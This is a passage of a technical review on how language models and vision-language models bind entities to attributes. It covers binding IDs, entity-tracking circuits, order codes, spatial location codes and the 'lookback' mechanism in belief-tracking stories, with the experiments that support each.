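The gap between representing a binding and answering correctly has also appeared in a wider set of models. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, on prompts containing eight pairs of a noun and an action word, then a block of random tokens, then a question. For the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyse, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt recovered the right answer in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight actions at random. In a second experiment on eight models, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed raised accuracy in all eight, by an average of 17 percentage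 points. Because the probe reads the attribute that the model has retrieved, or partly retrieved, rather than the binding ID, these results support the idea that models often represent a correct binding but fail to use it, but they don't support any particular account of how bindings are encoded. Vision-language models may have a rough counterpart to binding IDs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that they use positions in visual space as an index for binding features to objects, whatever the objects are.

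Sentences that link one word to two entities are awkward for any scheme in which a word carries a single ID. *Slot Machines* uses the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To say what Bob prepares, a model has to connect "drinks" with both Bob's preparing and Alice's consuming. Adding two binding vectors at "drinks" doesn't obviously work, because the sum would be another point in the binding subspace, and later layers might treat it as a third ID. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o did badly on such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them.

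In Qwen3-32B, the tokens that describe one character also encode the previous character's traits, in largely separate directions, so the difficulty isn't that a token can hold information about only one entity. The model uses the directions for the previous character to work out who came after whom, or whether two neighbouring characters conflict. It does not seem to use them to answer a direct question about who has a given trait, even though a probe can decode the answer from them.

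## Order-of-mention codes in entity tracking

Feng and Steinhardt showed that a model marks each pair with a code, but they did not show what the code records or which attention heads use it. Most research on these questions relies on one exercise, the box task. This research suggests that the code records order of mention, meaning whether the text introduced a box first, second or later.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the entity tracking task to test whether models keep track of things as a text goes on. The text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, such as moving the book from Box 1 into Box 2. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". The objects are random, so knowing what people usually keep in boxes doesn't help.

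Kim and Schuster had good reason to design a new test. Other researchers had earlier trained a probe to read the contents of beakers from a model's activations, and it was right about three quarters of the time. But Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6% of the test cases the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, so the probe could often succeed without tracking anything. In the other cases, it was right only 3.1% of the time.

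On the box task, only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had trained on code as well as text, could follow the changes without task-specific fine-tuning. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and again found that models trained on code did better.

Models now track entities much better than this, and even small ones can do it when the text is a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, generated short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked models and 48 people where one of the objects ended up. When people had to write down the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 70B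 and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were nearly perfect at every level. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level by 410 million. Replacing the objects with made-up words or implausible things made little difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. The small models' task was also easier than the box task, because they only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one, not list everything in a box.

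### The circuit that looks inside a box

To find the mechanism, researchers simplified the task to static lists by leaving out the operations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that earlier mechanistic work on ordinary pretrained models had covered only such lists.

A year before the paper on lookbacks, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) searched for the attention heads responsible for entity tracking in LLaMA-7B. Their prompts list seven boxes with one object each, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with a question such as "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of the question's wording and continuing it.

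They used *path patching*, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. The replacement signal came from a prompt about random boxes and objects. If the swap sharply lowers the probability of the right answer, that connection matters. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards, finding four groups of heads. When the question is about Box F, the groups work as follows.

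1. *Structure Reader* heads act at the "F" in the list. They attend to the words of the same clause and gather information about it.
2. *Position Detector* heads act at the "F" in the question. They read what the Structure Readers left at the earlier "F" and extract the position of the object.
3. *Position Transmitter* heads copy this position to the last token of the prompt.
4. *Value Fetcher* heads, also at the last token, use the position in their queries. This leads them to attend to "apple", and they copy the word into the output.

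The model thus passes along only a reference to "apple" until the last step, when it copies the word directly from its own token to the end of the prompt. To establish this, Prakash and colleagues moved the outputs of heads between prompts with different boxes and objects. As in the Alice and Bob example, they checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer or followed a reference in the current prompt. All the Value Fetchers carried the object, and about 70% of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carried the position. The Structure Readers passed neither test, nor a third one for the box label. They are named for where they attend, and their step is the least understood.

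The whole circuit has 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of each of the other 952 heads with its average and left the MLPs unchanged, accuracy stayed at 0.66, so these 72 heads are enough to reproduce the model's performance. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero, below the 0.14 expected from guessing among the seven objects. The random sets are a weak comparison because they evidently left the model unable even to name an object from the list.

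### What arithmetic training changed

Prakash and colleagues focused mainly on three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B: Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, trained on arithmetic problems, which contain no boxes, and Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations with users. The table gives each model's accuracy on the box questions, first with all its heads and then with only the 72 heads found in the original model.

| Model | Further training | All heads | 72 heads | Share recovered |
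|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Arithmetic training improved tracking by 16 percentage points, while training on conversations made almost no difference. The original circuit remained in all three models, and its heads kept their roles. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads also performed better than before, scoring 0.72 or 0.73, but this accounts for less than half of the gain. The rest depends on other heads. When the researchers repeated their search in the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one, and the additional heads had the same roles as the original heads.

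To locate the improvement, they ran LLaMA-7B and an arithmetic model on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B did as well as the arithmetic models when given the Value Fetchers' output, and it also improved substantially when given the Position Transmitters' output.

Prakash and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better Value Fetchers, but this experiment can't quite establish that. The output of a Value Fetcher already contains the answer, so moving it also carries over the benefit of every earlier step. The result for the Position Transmitters is more informative because LLaMA-7B received only a better reference and had to look up the object with its own heads. It was able to do so, which means the two models encode positions in compatible ways, even after one of them was trained on thousands of arithmetic problems.

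This is good evidence that training on one skill can strengthen an existing circuit for another. But it comes from one base model and one task, and the researchers did not test whether the 72 heads also help with arithmetic. If they do, that would explain the improvement and support the idea of a shared routine. Otherwise, arithmetic training may have helped less directly, for instance by making the model's representations cleaner overall.

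Drożdż and Heilbron found something similar for instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 52 percentage points when the models had to write the answer. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers, tuning brought no general improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already track the objects, and instruction tuning mostly taught them to report the result.

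### A direction for first, second and third

In Prakash and colleagues' prompts, the third object always appears at the same token index, so "position" could mean either its place in the list or its distance from the start of the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) separated the two in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They call the code for place in the list the *ordering ID* (OI).

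They collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box label in the question for 1,000 texts with seven boxes each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along the first of these directions in order of mention, regardless of their labels.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues pushed activations along it. If $B$ projects an activation onto the top two directions and $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the activation for a box with OI $k$ (counting from zero), then the average shift from the first box to a later one, and the edit that applies it, are

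$$\mathbf{s}_{0\to k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(B\mathbf{x}_k^{(i)}-B\mathbf{x}_0^{(i)}\right),\qquad \mathbf{x}_0^{*}=\mathbf{x}_0+\alpha B^\top\mathbf{s}_{0\to k}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is close to the mean intervention on binding vectors, except that it changes only two directions and acts on the question instead of the list.

They also tried a simpler edit that moves along the first direction in equal steps. One text puts coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in other boxes. Asked what Box Z contains, the model answered "stone" after one step, "map" after both two and three, and then "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the coat. Each OI seems to cover a stretch of the line, and a fixed step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it. On average, the model favoured each object most strongly at about the number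 of steps that matches its place in the list. This pattern also held for texts about people who sell, move or push things, and in models from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia families. It held in FLoat-7B too, so the order code survives arithmetic training along with the circuit.

Two further experiments separated order from token position. In one, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the main direction correlated highly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

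In the other experiment, they repeated a sentence about one fixed box until boxes with different places in the order were at the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order of mention. A code based on the number of tokens or sentences would have been the same for all of them, so the model appears to count only new boxes, not repeated mentions.

An order code is compatible with position independence. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations, the model had already stored the code in them, so the move didn't change it. Filler sentences change the positions before the model writes the code, but they don't change the order in which entities first appear, so the code stays the same.

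A weakness of order codes for binding is that any list has an order, whether or not its items belong together. Dai and colleagues tested this with texts that mention an apple and Box E without putting one inside the other ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). The order codes of the objects and boxes still matched almost as well as in the normal texts. Matching order codes therefore help the model choose which object to retrieve if there is a relation, but hardly help it determine whether there is one, so that information must come from something else.

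They examined only the question, and could not say how the model writes the code in the list or which heads read it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the code inside the attention heads themselves, in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Their prompts contain nine objects in nine boxes and ask which box holds, say, the jam. For each of nine heads that often attend to the right box, they compared how the query $\mathbf{q}$ at the last token relates to the keys $\mathbf{k}$ at the boxes:

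$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top\mid\text{same order}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top\mid\text{different order}\right]$$

"Same order" means that the box has the same position in the list as the object in question. If order had no effect on a head, the two averages would be equal and $\Delta C$ would be zero. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which queries and keys match by order, usually only two or three.

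When Lee and colleagues swapped this part of the keys of two boxes, some of the head's attention moved from the correct box to the other one, even for objects they had not used to find the directions. So these heads match order codes, but even in a list of nine they also match the object's identity, along another nine or ten directions. Most of the attention moved only when the researchers swapped both parts.

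Steele and colleagues treat the binding ID, the ordering ID and the "position" in the LLaMA-7B circuit as the same mechanism. The evidence is consistent with this, but much of it is indirect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred changes in the binding ID from the model's answers and did not observe the link between the binding ID and the ordering ID.

### One index for the entity and one for the relation

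A single order code is enough when each box has one object, but it doesn't distinguish between several facts about the same entity, such as where a table was made and where it was designed. In 2026, Dai and colleagues found the grid described earlier, in which an entity index and a relation index together identify a cell for each attribute. They call this a *cell-based binding representation*.

One of their texts describes a table manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, then a brush designed in France and crafted in China. The table is entity 1 and the brush is entity 2. Manufacturing is relation 1 and design is relation 2, because the text introduces them in that order. Australia belongs in cell (1, 1) and Italy in (1, 2). France belongs in (2, 2) and China in (2, 1), although the text names France first, because the relation index follows the type of relation and not a word's position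 in its sentence.

To find these indices in the activations, they used partial least squares regression. Principal component analysis looks for directions in which the activations vary most, for whatever reason. Partial least squares looks for directions that vary together with given labels. If each row of $H$ is the activation at one attribute and each row of $Y$ holds its two indices, the first direction $\mathbf{w}$ solves

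$$\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=\|\mathbf{c}\|=1}\ \mathrm{cov}(H\mathbf{w},\,Y\mathbf{c})$$

and the later ones capture what remains. In layer 15, two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. A method that is given the labels could find a pattern by chance, but the fit was poor when the researchers assigned the labels at random. The grid appears in the plane of the top two directions.

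They then moved attributes around this plane. If $W$ projects an activation $\mathbf{h}$ onto the plane and $\mathbf{p}$ is the target point, the edit is

$$\mathbf{h}^{*}=\mathbf{h}+\alpha W^\top(\mathbf{p}-W\mathbf{h})$$

They tried 10,000 target points, and the model favoured each attribute most in its own cell.

Dai and colleagues used a second set of interventions to test how the model chooses a cell. The question, "given like table to Australia, brush to", gives an example and leaves the relation unstated. They propose that the model takes relation 1 from "Australia" and entity 2 from "brush", combines them at the last token, and looks for the attribute in cell (2, 1), which is China. When they shifted the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2, the model's answer moved towards France, as predicted. Shifting the entity index at the queried word, or either index at the last token,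 also had the predicted effect.

The results were similar in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and across five domains (countries, cities, jobs, personal relationships and objects). The grid remained when the researchers removed some of the facts about later entities or changed their order. A projection fitted to one of these versions of the texts predicted the indices in another with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Transfer between domains was less consistent, with $R^2$ typically between 0.45 and 0.8.

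The relation index also depends on what the relations mean, so it is not a pure order code. In one text, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The codes for "coach" and "editor" were similar, and so were those for "guard" and "student". The order of the relations alone does not explain this, because the groups changed when the researchers changed which relations had similar meanings.

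An intermediate fact can also link the entity index to an attribute. In texts where a CEO lives in Canada and "the person living in Canada is female", a projection predicted the right person's index from "female" in 95% of cases that matched gender stereotypes and 94% of those that contradicted them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated text. In a collection of real documents, the researchers could find the signal when the passages resembled the texts used to fit the projection.

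### Binding in models that read images

A vision-language model also has to bind colours to shapes, because an image with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. An image has no order of mention, so the model needs another index. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports that Qwen2-VL-7B uses location.

The model had to complete a caption by describing the one object it had not yet mentioned. At the last token, the model's activations first encoded where that object was, most clearly around layer 19, and only later its colour and shape. *Position ID heads*, mostly in layers 18 to 21, seem to compute the object's location, and *feature retrieval heads*, in layers 21 to 27, seem to use it to attend to that part of the image and copy the object's features.

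The main intervention closely resembles the one for binding vectors. The researchers added the average difference between the keys at two locations to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When they did this in the layers of the feature retrieval heads, the model gave the wrong object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

Weak location codes also explain many of the model's mistakes. In images of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects looked very different and 59% when they shared colours and shapes. Replacing the last token's activation with the average from the easier images with the same target location raised accuracy on the harder images to 70%. The study covers only this model.

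*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* examined five models from three families to find out where the location information comes from. A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, which turns an image into a grid of tokens, and a language model that reads them. Both components supplied order information, but the encoder's contribution was more important.

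The encoder spreads order information over whole strips of the image, including empty background. When the researchers swapped only the tokens of the left and right objects, the answer did not reliably change, but it did when they also swapped the strips around them. When they removed the encoder's order information, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. The language model now formed its own order code at the objects' tokens in its middle layers, apparently as a backup.

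On photographs, strengthening the encoder's order directions corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the strength separately for each image.

There is some evidence that models use one code for both rows and columns of objects in images. Directions found with objects in a row corrected 33% of the errors about above and below, almost as many as directions found with objects in a column (35%). Between text and images, the evidence supports only a similar procedure, in which the model works out an object's index and then uses it to retrieve a feature. The text code follows the order in which entities appear and is found at a few tokens, while the encoder's code follows locations in two dimensions and extends across the background. If text and images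 share a code, it is most likely in the language model's backup, which forms at the objects' own tokens, as the order code does in text. The experiments in both papers don't test this, because they exchange activations between images rather than between an image and a written list.

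## Lookbacks in stories about false beliefs

A question about a belief gives the model two things to look up, a character and an object, instead of the one in a question about a box. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, answers belief questions about very simple stories. They found that the model attaches order codes to the characters, the objects and their contents, then retrieves the answer through several steps of the same form, which they call *lookbacks*.

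### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback starts from a piece of reference information at one token, such as the code for "second character". Attention copies this *source reference* to two other tokens. One copy, the *address*, is stored at the same token as the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a token further on in the text, where the model will need the payload.

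An attention head at the later token then joins the two. Its query comes from the pointer, and its key comes from the address. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the pointer, $\mathbf{a}$ the address and $\mathbf{m}$ the payload, the head gives the earlier token a high weight when

$$(W_Q\mathbf{p})\cdot(W_K\mathbf{a})$$

is large. It then adds roughly $W_OW_V\mathbf{m}$ to the residual stream of the later token, where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical vectors. They only have to match after the query and key matrices have transformed them.

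A lookback resembles what an *induction head* does to continue repeated sequences, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text has mentioned "Carla Jones" and the word "Carla" appears again. An earlier head has copied the identity of the first "Carla" onto "Jones". The induction head at the new "Carla" looks for a token that came after "Carla", finds "Jones" and predicts it. The model makes only one copy here, because the second "Carla" is already in the text. In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both places, so it can look something up from a token that has nothing in common with the source. In the stories below, that token is the colon after "Answer".

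This contrast applies to induction heads in the narrow sense. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also match items that are similar but not identical. In both mechanisms, a query matches a key that an earlier head has prepared.

Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training to predict the next word would favour lookbacks. The story comes before the question, and its tokens cannot attend to anything later. With ten characters and ten objects, there are 100 possible questions about who believes what. The model can label whatever might matter and build a pointer once the question appears, instead of working out every answer in advance. Prakash and colleagues offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

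Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, examined the internal state of OLMo-2-7B at several points in training, after the model had read a question about a list of facts. At first, this state seemed to depend on which person the question named. By 42 billion tokens of training, it depended on the fact's order in the list, although the model could not yet answer reliably. So next-word training produces pointers of this kind early, but this doesn't show that they form because of uncertainty about future questions.

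### A story about two drinks

Prakash and colleagues created a dataset called CausalToM ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think). In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. A question follows, such as what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

The researchers created a new dataset, CausalToM, because interchange interventions require pairs of stories that differ in one controlled respect. In existing datasets, changing one element often makes the rest of the story incoherent. For example, if opening a gate causes a flood, the flood makes no sense in a version where the gate stays closed. CausalToM stories have no such dependencies, so the researchers could freely combine 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents (which they call *states*).

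The prompt also includes instructions that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. The model is therefore given this principle and only has to apply it. Even so, only three of the 15 models tested got more than 80% right both with and without statements about who could see whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without such statements and 92% with them, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%. All the interventions used stories that the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't explain why other models fail.

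Prakash and colleagues propose that the model finds out what Carla believes about the cup in five steps.

1. It gives "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" the order code for the first of their kind, and "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" the code for the second.
2. It copies the codes of each character and object to the drink in the same sentence. The token "coffee" now holds an address, "second character, second object", beside its own code, "second state".
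3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up their codes from the story. The model passes these codes to the final colon, where they form a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee" and brings back the code "second state".
5. In the *answer lookback*, the code "second state" is itself the pointer. It matches the copy of the same code at "coffee" and brings back the word.

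The route is surprisingly indirect, since both lookbacks go to the same token and the binding lookback could have fetched the word straight away.

The binding step can be written compactly. If $c_k$ and $o_k$ are the codes of the character and object in sentence $k$, and $q_c$ and $q_o$ are those of the character and object in the question, the model looks for the $k$ with

$$(c_k,o_k)=(q_c,q_o)$$

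and retrieves the state code $s_k$. Asked what Bob believes about the cup, it has the pointer $(1,2)$, which matches neither $(1,1)$ nor $(2,2)$, and it should answer "unknown". The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues write out has no step for this case. An attention head cannot simply return nothing, because its weights always add up to one, so some other process must detect the failed match and produce the word "unknown".

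That gap matters because these questions make the task about belief. When neither character sees the other, Carla believes her cup contains what she put in it, so finding the answer is ordinary entity tracking with a two-part key.

### Why "beer" is informative

Prakash and colleagues tested the steps in reverse order, starting with the answer lookback, and used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment. The conference slides by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, show one pair in full. The original is the story above, to which the model answers "coffee". In the counterfactual, Carla first fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. The question is again what Carla believes the cup contains, and the model answers "tea".

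The researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the counterfactual run into the original run. The model's answer then depends on what the vector holds.

| Content of the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word that answers the question | tea |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| A code for the first in order | beer |

The model answered "tea" in all 80 cases when the vector was copied after layer 56. It consistently answered "beer" when the vector was copied anywhere between layers 34 and 52.

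Like "Paris" in the example of Alice and Bob, "beer" isn't the answer to either prompt, and the counterfactual story doesn't mention beer. This suggests a reference to the first drink, which the later layers looked up in the original story. The result also rules out a reference by name, since Carla's cup contains coffee in the original. The model evidently keeps a code at the colon for about 18 layers and replaces it with a word between layers 52 and 56.

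One weakness of this design is that the original story mentions only two drinks, so anything that steers the model away from "coffee" but keeps it choosing among the drinks in the story will lead to "beer". Zhou makes the same point about lists of two facts and therefore used lists of four, with facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat". In one experiment, Zhou replaced the state at the last token of a prompt with the corresponding state from another prompt, which had a different list and asked about a fact in a different position. If that state was a pointer to the third fact, the model should give the third fact in the original prompt's list.

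It did so in 81% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 72% in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the other list's question was about the same position as the model's own question, those answers appeared in only 2%, 14% and 6% of cases. The models rarely gave the other list's answer. This is good evidence that "beer" resulted from a redirected pointer, though it comes from smaller models and from questions about plain facts rather than beliefs.

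Zhou's results also leave open whether the codes represent the order of characters and objects separately or the order of the events they appear in. In CausalToM, every sentence introduces one character, one object and one drink, so the second character always belongs to the second event. Zhou separated person order from fact order with lists like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the state after a question about Carol was closer to the typical state for a second fact than to the typical state for a third in at least 96% of cases. Prakash and colleagues describe separate codes for characters and objects, but these could therefore be one code for the event. A mismatch between Bob's event and the cup's event would still indicate that Bob has no belief about the cup.

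Prakash and colleagues got the same answers when they replaced only a small subspace of the vector at the colon. To find it, they collected activations from 500 samples, computed their singular vectors, and trained a mask that keeps some of these directions and discards the rest. With $m_i$ near 1 for a direction that the mask keeps and near 0 for one it discards, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{predicted answer})+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

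so the mask has to produce the answer that the hypothesis predicts with as few directions as possible. They trained it on 80 pairs and checked it on another 80.

On their project page, Prakash and colleagues note that the Value Fetcher heads in LLaMA-7B's circuit for the box task carry out a step similar to the answer lookback. Entity tracking and belief stories are therefore alike in procedure, at least in the final step. The comparison doesn't show whether they share heads, because the two experiments used different models.

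### Where the pointer and the address come from

The "beer" result shows that the colon holds an order code, but not how the code got there. The patched model would also answer "beer" if the binding lookback had not yet happened and the colon still held "first character, first object". Evidence for the binding lookback therefore has to come from other tokens.

In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the same names, objects and drinks but the two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual, and did the same for "coffee". Each vector still represented the same word but now carried the other word's order codes. When asked about Carla's cup, the model still looked up "second character, second object". That address was now at "beer", so the model answered "beer". The effect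 was strongest when they swapped the vectors between layers 33 and 38.

This result is puzzling. The two drink tokens also hold the addresses for the answer lookback, which happens only after layer 52. The swap exchanges those addresses too, so on the proposed account it should keep changing the answer well past layer 38. The answer lookback may depend on something besides the vectors at these two tokens, such as copies at neighbouring tokens. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding information for the names in their task was spread over two tokens.

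Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from one source. The researchers changed the order codes at the characters and objects in the story. If the model copies these codes both to the drinks and to the question, the pointer and the address should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it did. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the address stayed the same while the pointer changed. The pointer then led to the wrong drink, and the model answered "beer". This effect appeared when they changed the codes at any layer from 20 to 34.

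These two results are the best evidence that the mechanism fits the definition of a lookback, because they depend on there being two copies of one reference. Further patches showed that the pointer reaches the colon through the character and the object in the question. Changing the code at either one could change the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink, as expected if the lookup works only when both parts of the key match.

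The table brings the experiments together in the order in which the model carries out the steps.

| Information | Tokens that hold it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order codes of characters and objects | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and state code | The drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the right drink | The final colon | 34–52 |
| The word for the drink | The final colon | After 56 |

### When one character can see another

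Some CausalToM stories add two sentences about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions". Bob now knows what is in Carla's cup, so the model should answer "coffee" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third retrieval, the *visibility lookback*. The model creates a code, the *visibility ID*, at the visibility sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and passes another to the question tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the question tokens receive information about the observed character.

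To test this, the researchers used pairs of stories that differ in what the characters can see. In one original story, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can see the other. The model says Karen's belief about the jar is "unknown". In the counterfactual story, the character in Karen's place can see the other character. If the researchers transfer the right information from the counterfactual to the original, the model should say Karen believes the jar contains coffee.

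Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence had this effect between layers 10 and 23, while copying those of the question and answer tokens had it only after layer 31. Neither worked alone between layers 24 and 31, but copying both worked at every layer from 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues take the gap as a sign of a pointer and an address, because changing only one would leave them mismatched.

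A simpler process could also leave a gap. If several heads moved the information gradually over those layers, a patch at the visibility sentence would come too late for the part that had already moved, and a patch at the question would miss the part that hadn't moved yet. The evidence for a visibility lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence from the drinks experiments, which avoid this ambiguity because the researchers could hold the address fixed while changing the pointer and predict a particular wrong answer.

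What it retrieves is also uncertain. To investigate, the researchers prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier parts of the prompt, then restored the connection layer by layer. Blocking its access to the sentence about the observed character's action, to the first visibility sentence, or to both made the intervention less effective. Up to about layer 15, this could be simply because the second visibility sentence had not yet received the order codes of the characters it mentions. But the intervention's effect stayed weak after that, especially with both sentences blocked, so the second visibility sentence apparently gathers more than those codes.

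Prakash and colleagues speculate that this is the order code of the observed character, which the model later uses to find the right drink. That fits the rest of their account, but they have not established it. In a story with only two characters, a mark indicating that a character saw everything would work as well as a code identifying whom that character saw. Only stories with at least three characters could distinguish these possibilities.

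Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give further evidence that models work out beliefs from visibility. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Three models with about 7 billion parameters could reliably say what colour Carol thinks the cup is, while three with about 3 billion could not. Switching which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed Qwen's answer. These tests alter only the text, so they show that the model uses visibility but not which attention heads are responsible.

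### Larger models and a third character

Prakash and colleagues repeated their main experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from a different developer. The same patches had the predicted effects in both, which is strong evidence that the steps are not specific to one model. Searching for subspaces in these models would have taken too much computation, so the researchers replaced only whole vectors.

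The experiments also included stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models could answer questions about these stories when nobody saw anyone else, but none did so consistently when the story included statements about visibility. Interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, limited to the stories without visibility, again supported the binding and answer lookbacks. This partly addresses the concern that the model just chooses "the other drink". The question about the visibility lookback remains open because the models don't reliably answer questions about the stories that could settle it.

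Three characters is still a small number. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that retrieval by position works well near the beginning or end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models rely more on other cues.

### Similar steps in different subspaces

CausalToM stories all follow a few templates, so Prakash and colleagues also used a more varied benchmark, BigToM. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built it from 200 causal outlines, each specifying what a character wants, does, sees and believes. GPT-4 filled in the outlines, and combining the sentences for each outline in 25 ways gave 5,000 test items. In one item, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor should believe that the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the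 swap, and oat milk if she doesn't.

A character in this story can have an outdated belief, unlike in a CausalToM story. The same pitcher held both kinds of milk at different times, so the character and the object together do not identify a single answer. The model also has to compute whether the newer fact replaces the older one.

Prakash and colleagues could run only some of their experiments on BigToM because its stories don't allow precise counterfactuals. For the answer lookback, they took the vector at the last token of one story and inserted it into an unrelated one. In one pair, the correct answer to the source story was the first of its two states, "thrilling plot", while the correct answer to the target story, about Noor, was the second, "almond milk". After the patch, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. The pointer from the source story thus worked in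 the target story, and since the two differ in wording and layout, it is unlikely to be simply a fixed token position.

The layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were similar for both datasets.

| Patch that had the predicted effect | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the answer, at the last token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer itself, at the last token | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence alone | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
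| Question tokens alone, for visibility | After 31 | After 26 |

Patching at the character's name in the question worked in BigToM between layers 9 and 28, much as it did in CausalToM. The researchers did not reproduce the swaps at the states, so the evidence for the binding lookback in BigToM is incomplete. They call these results preliminary.

Prakash and colleagues also found that the subspaces holding the information are not shared between the datasets. At the last token, for example, the pointer encodes the order of the correct state in both datasets, but in significantly different subspaces. They mention this at the end of an appendix and leave the explanation to future work. It is one of their most important results for the question of whether tasks share a mechanism.

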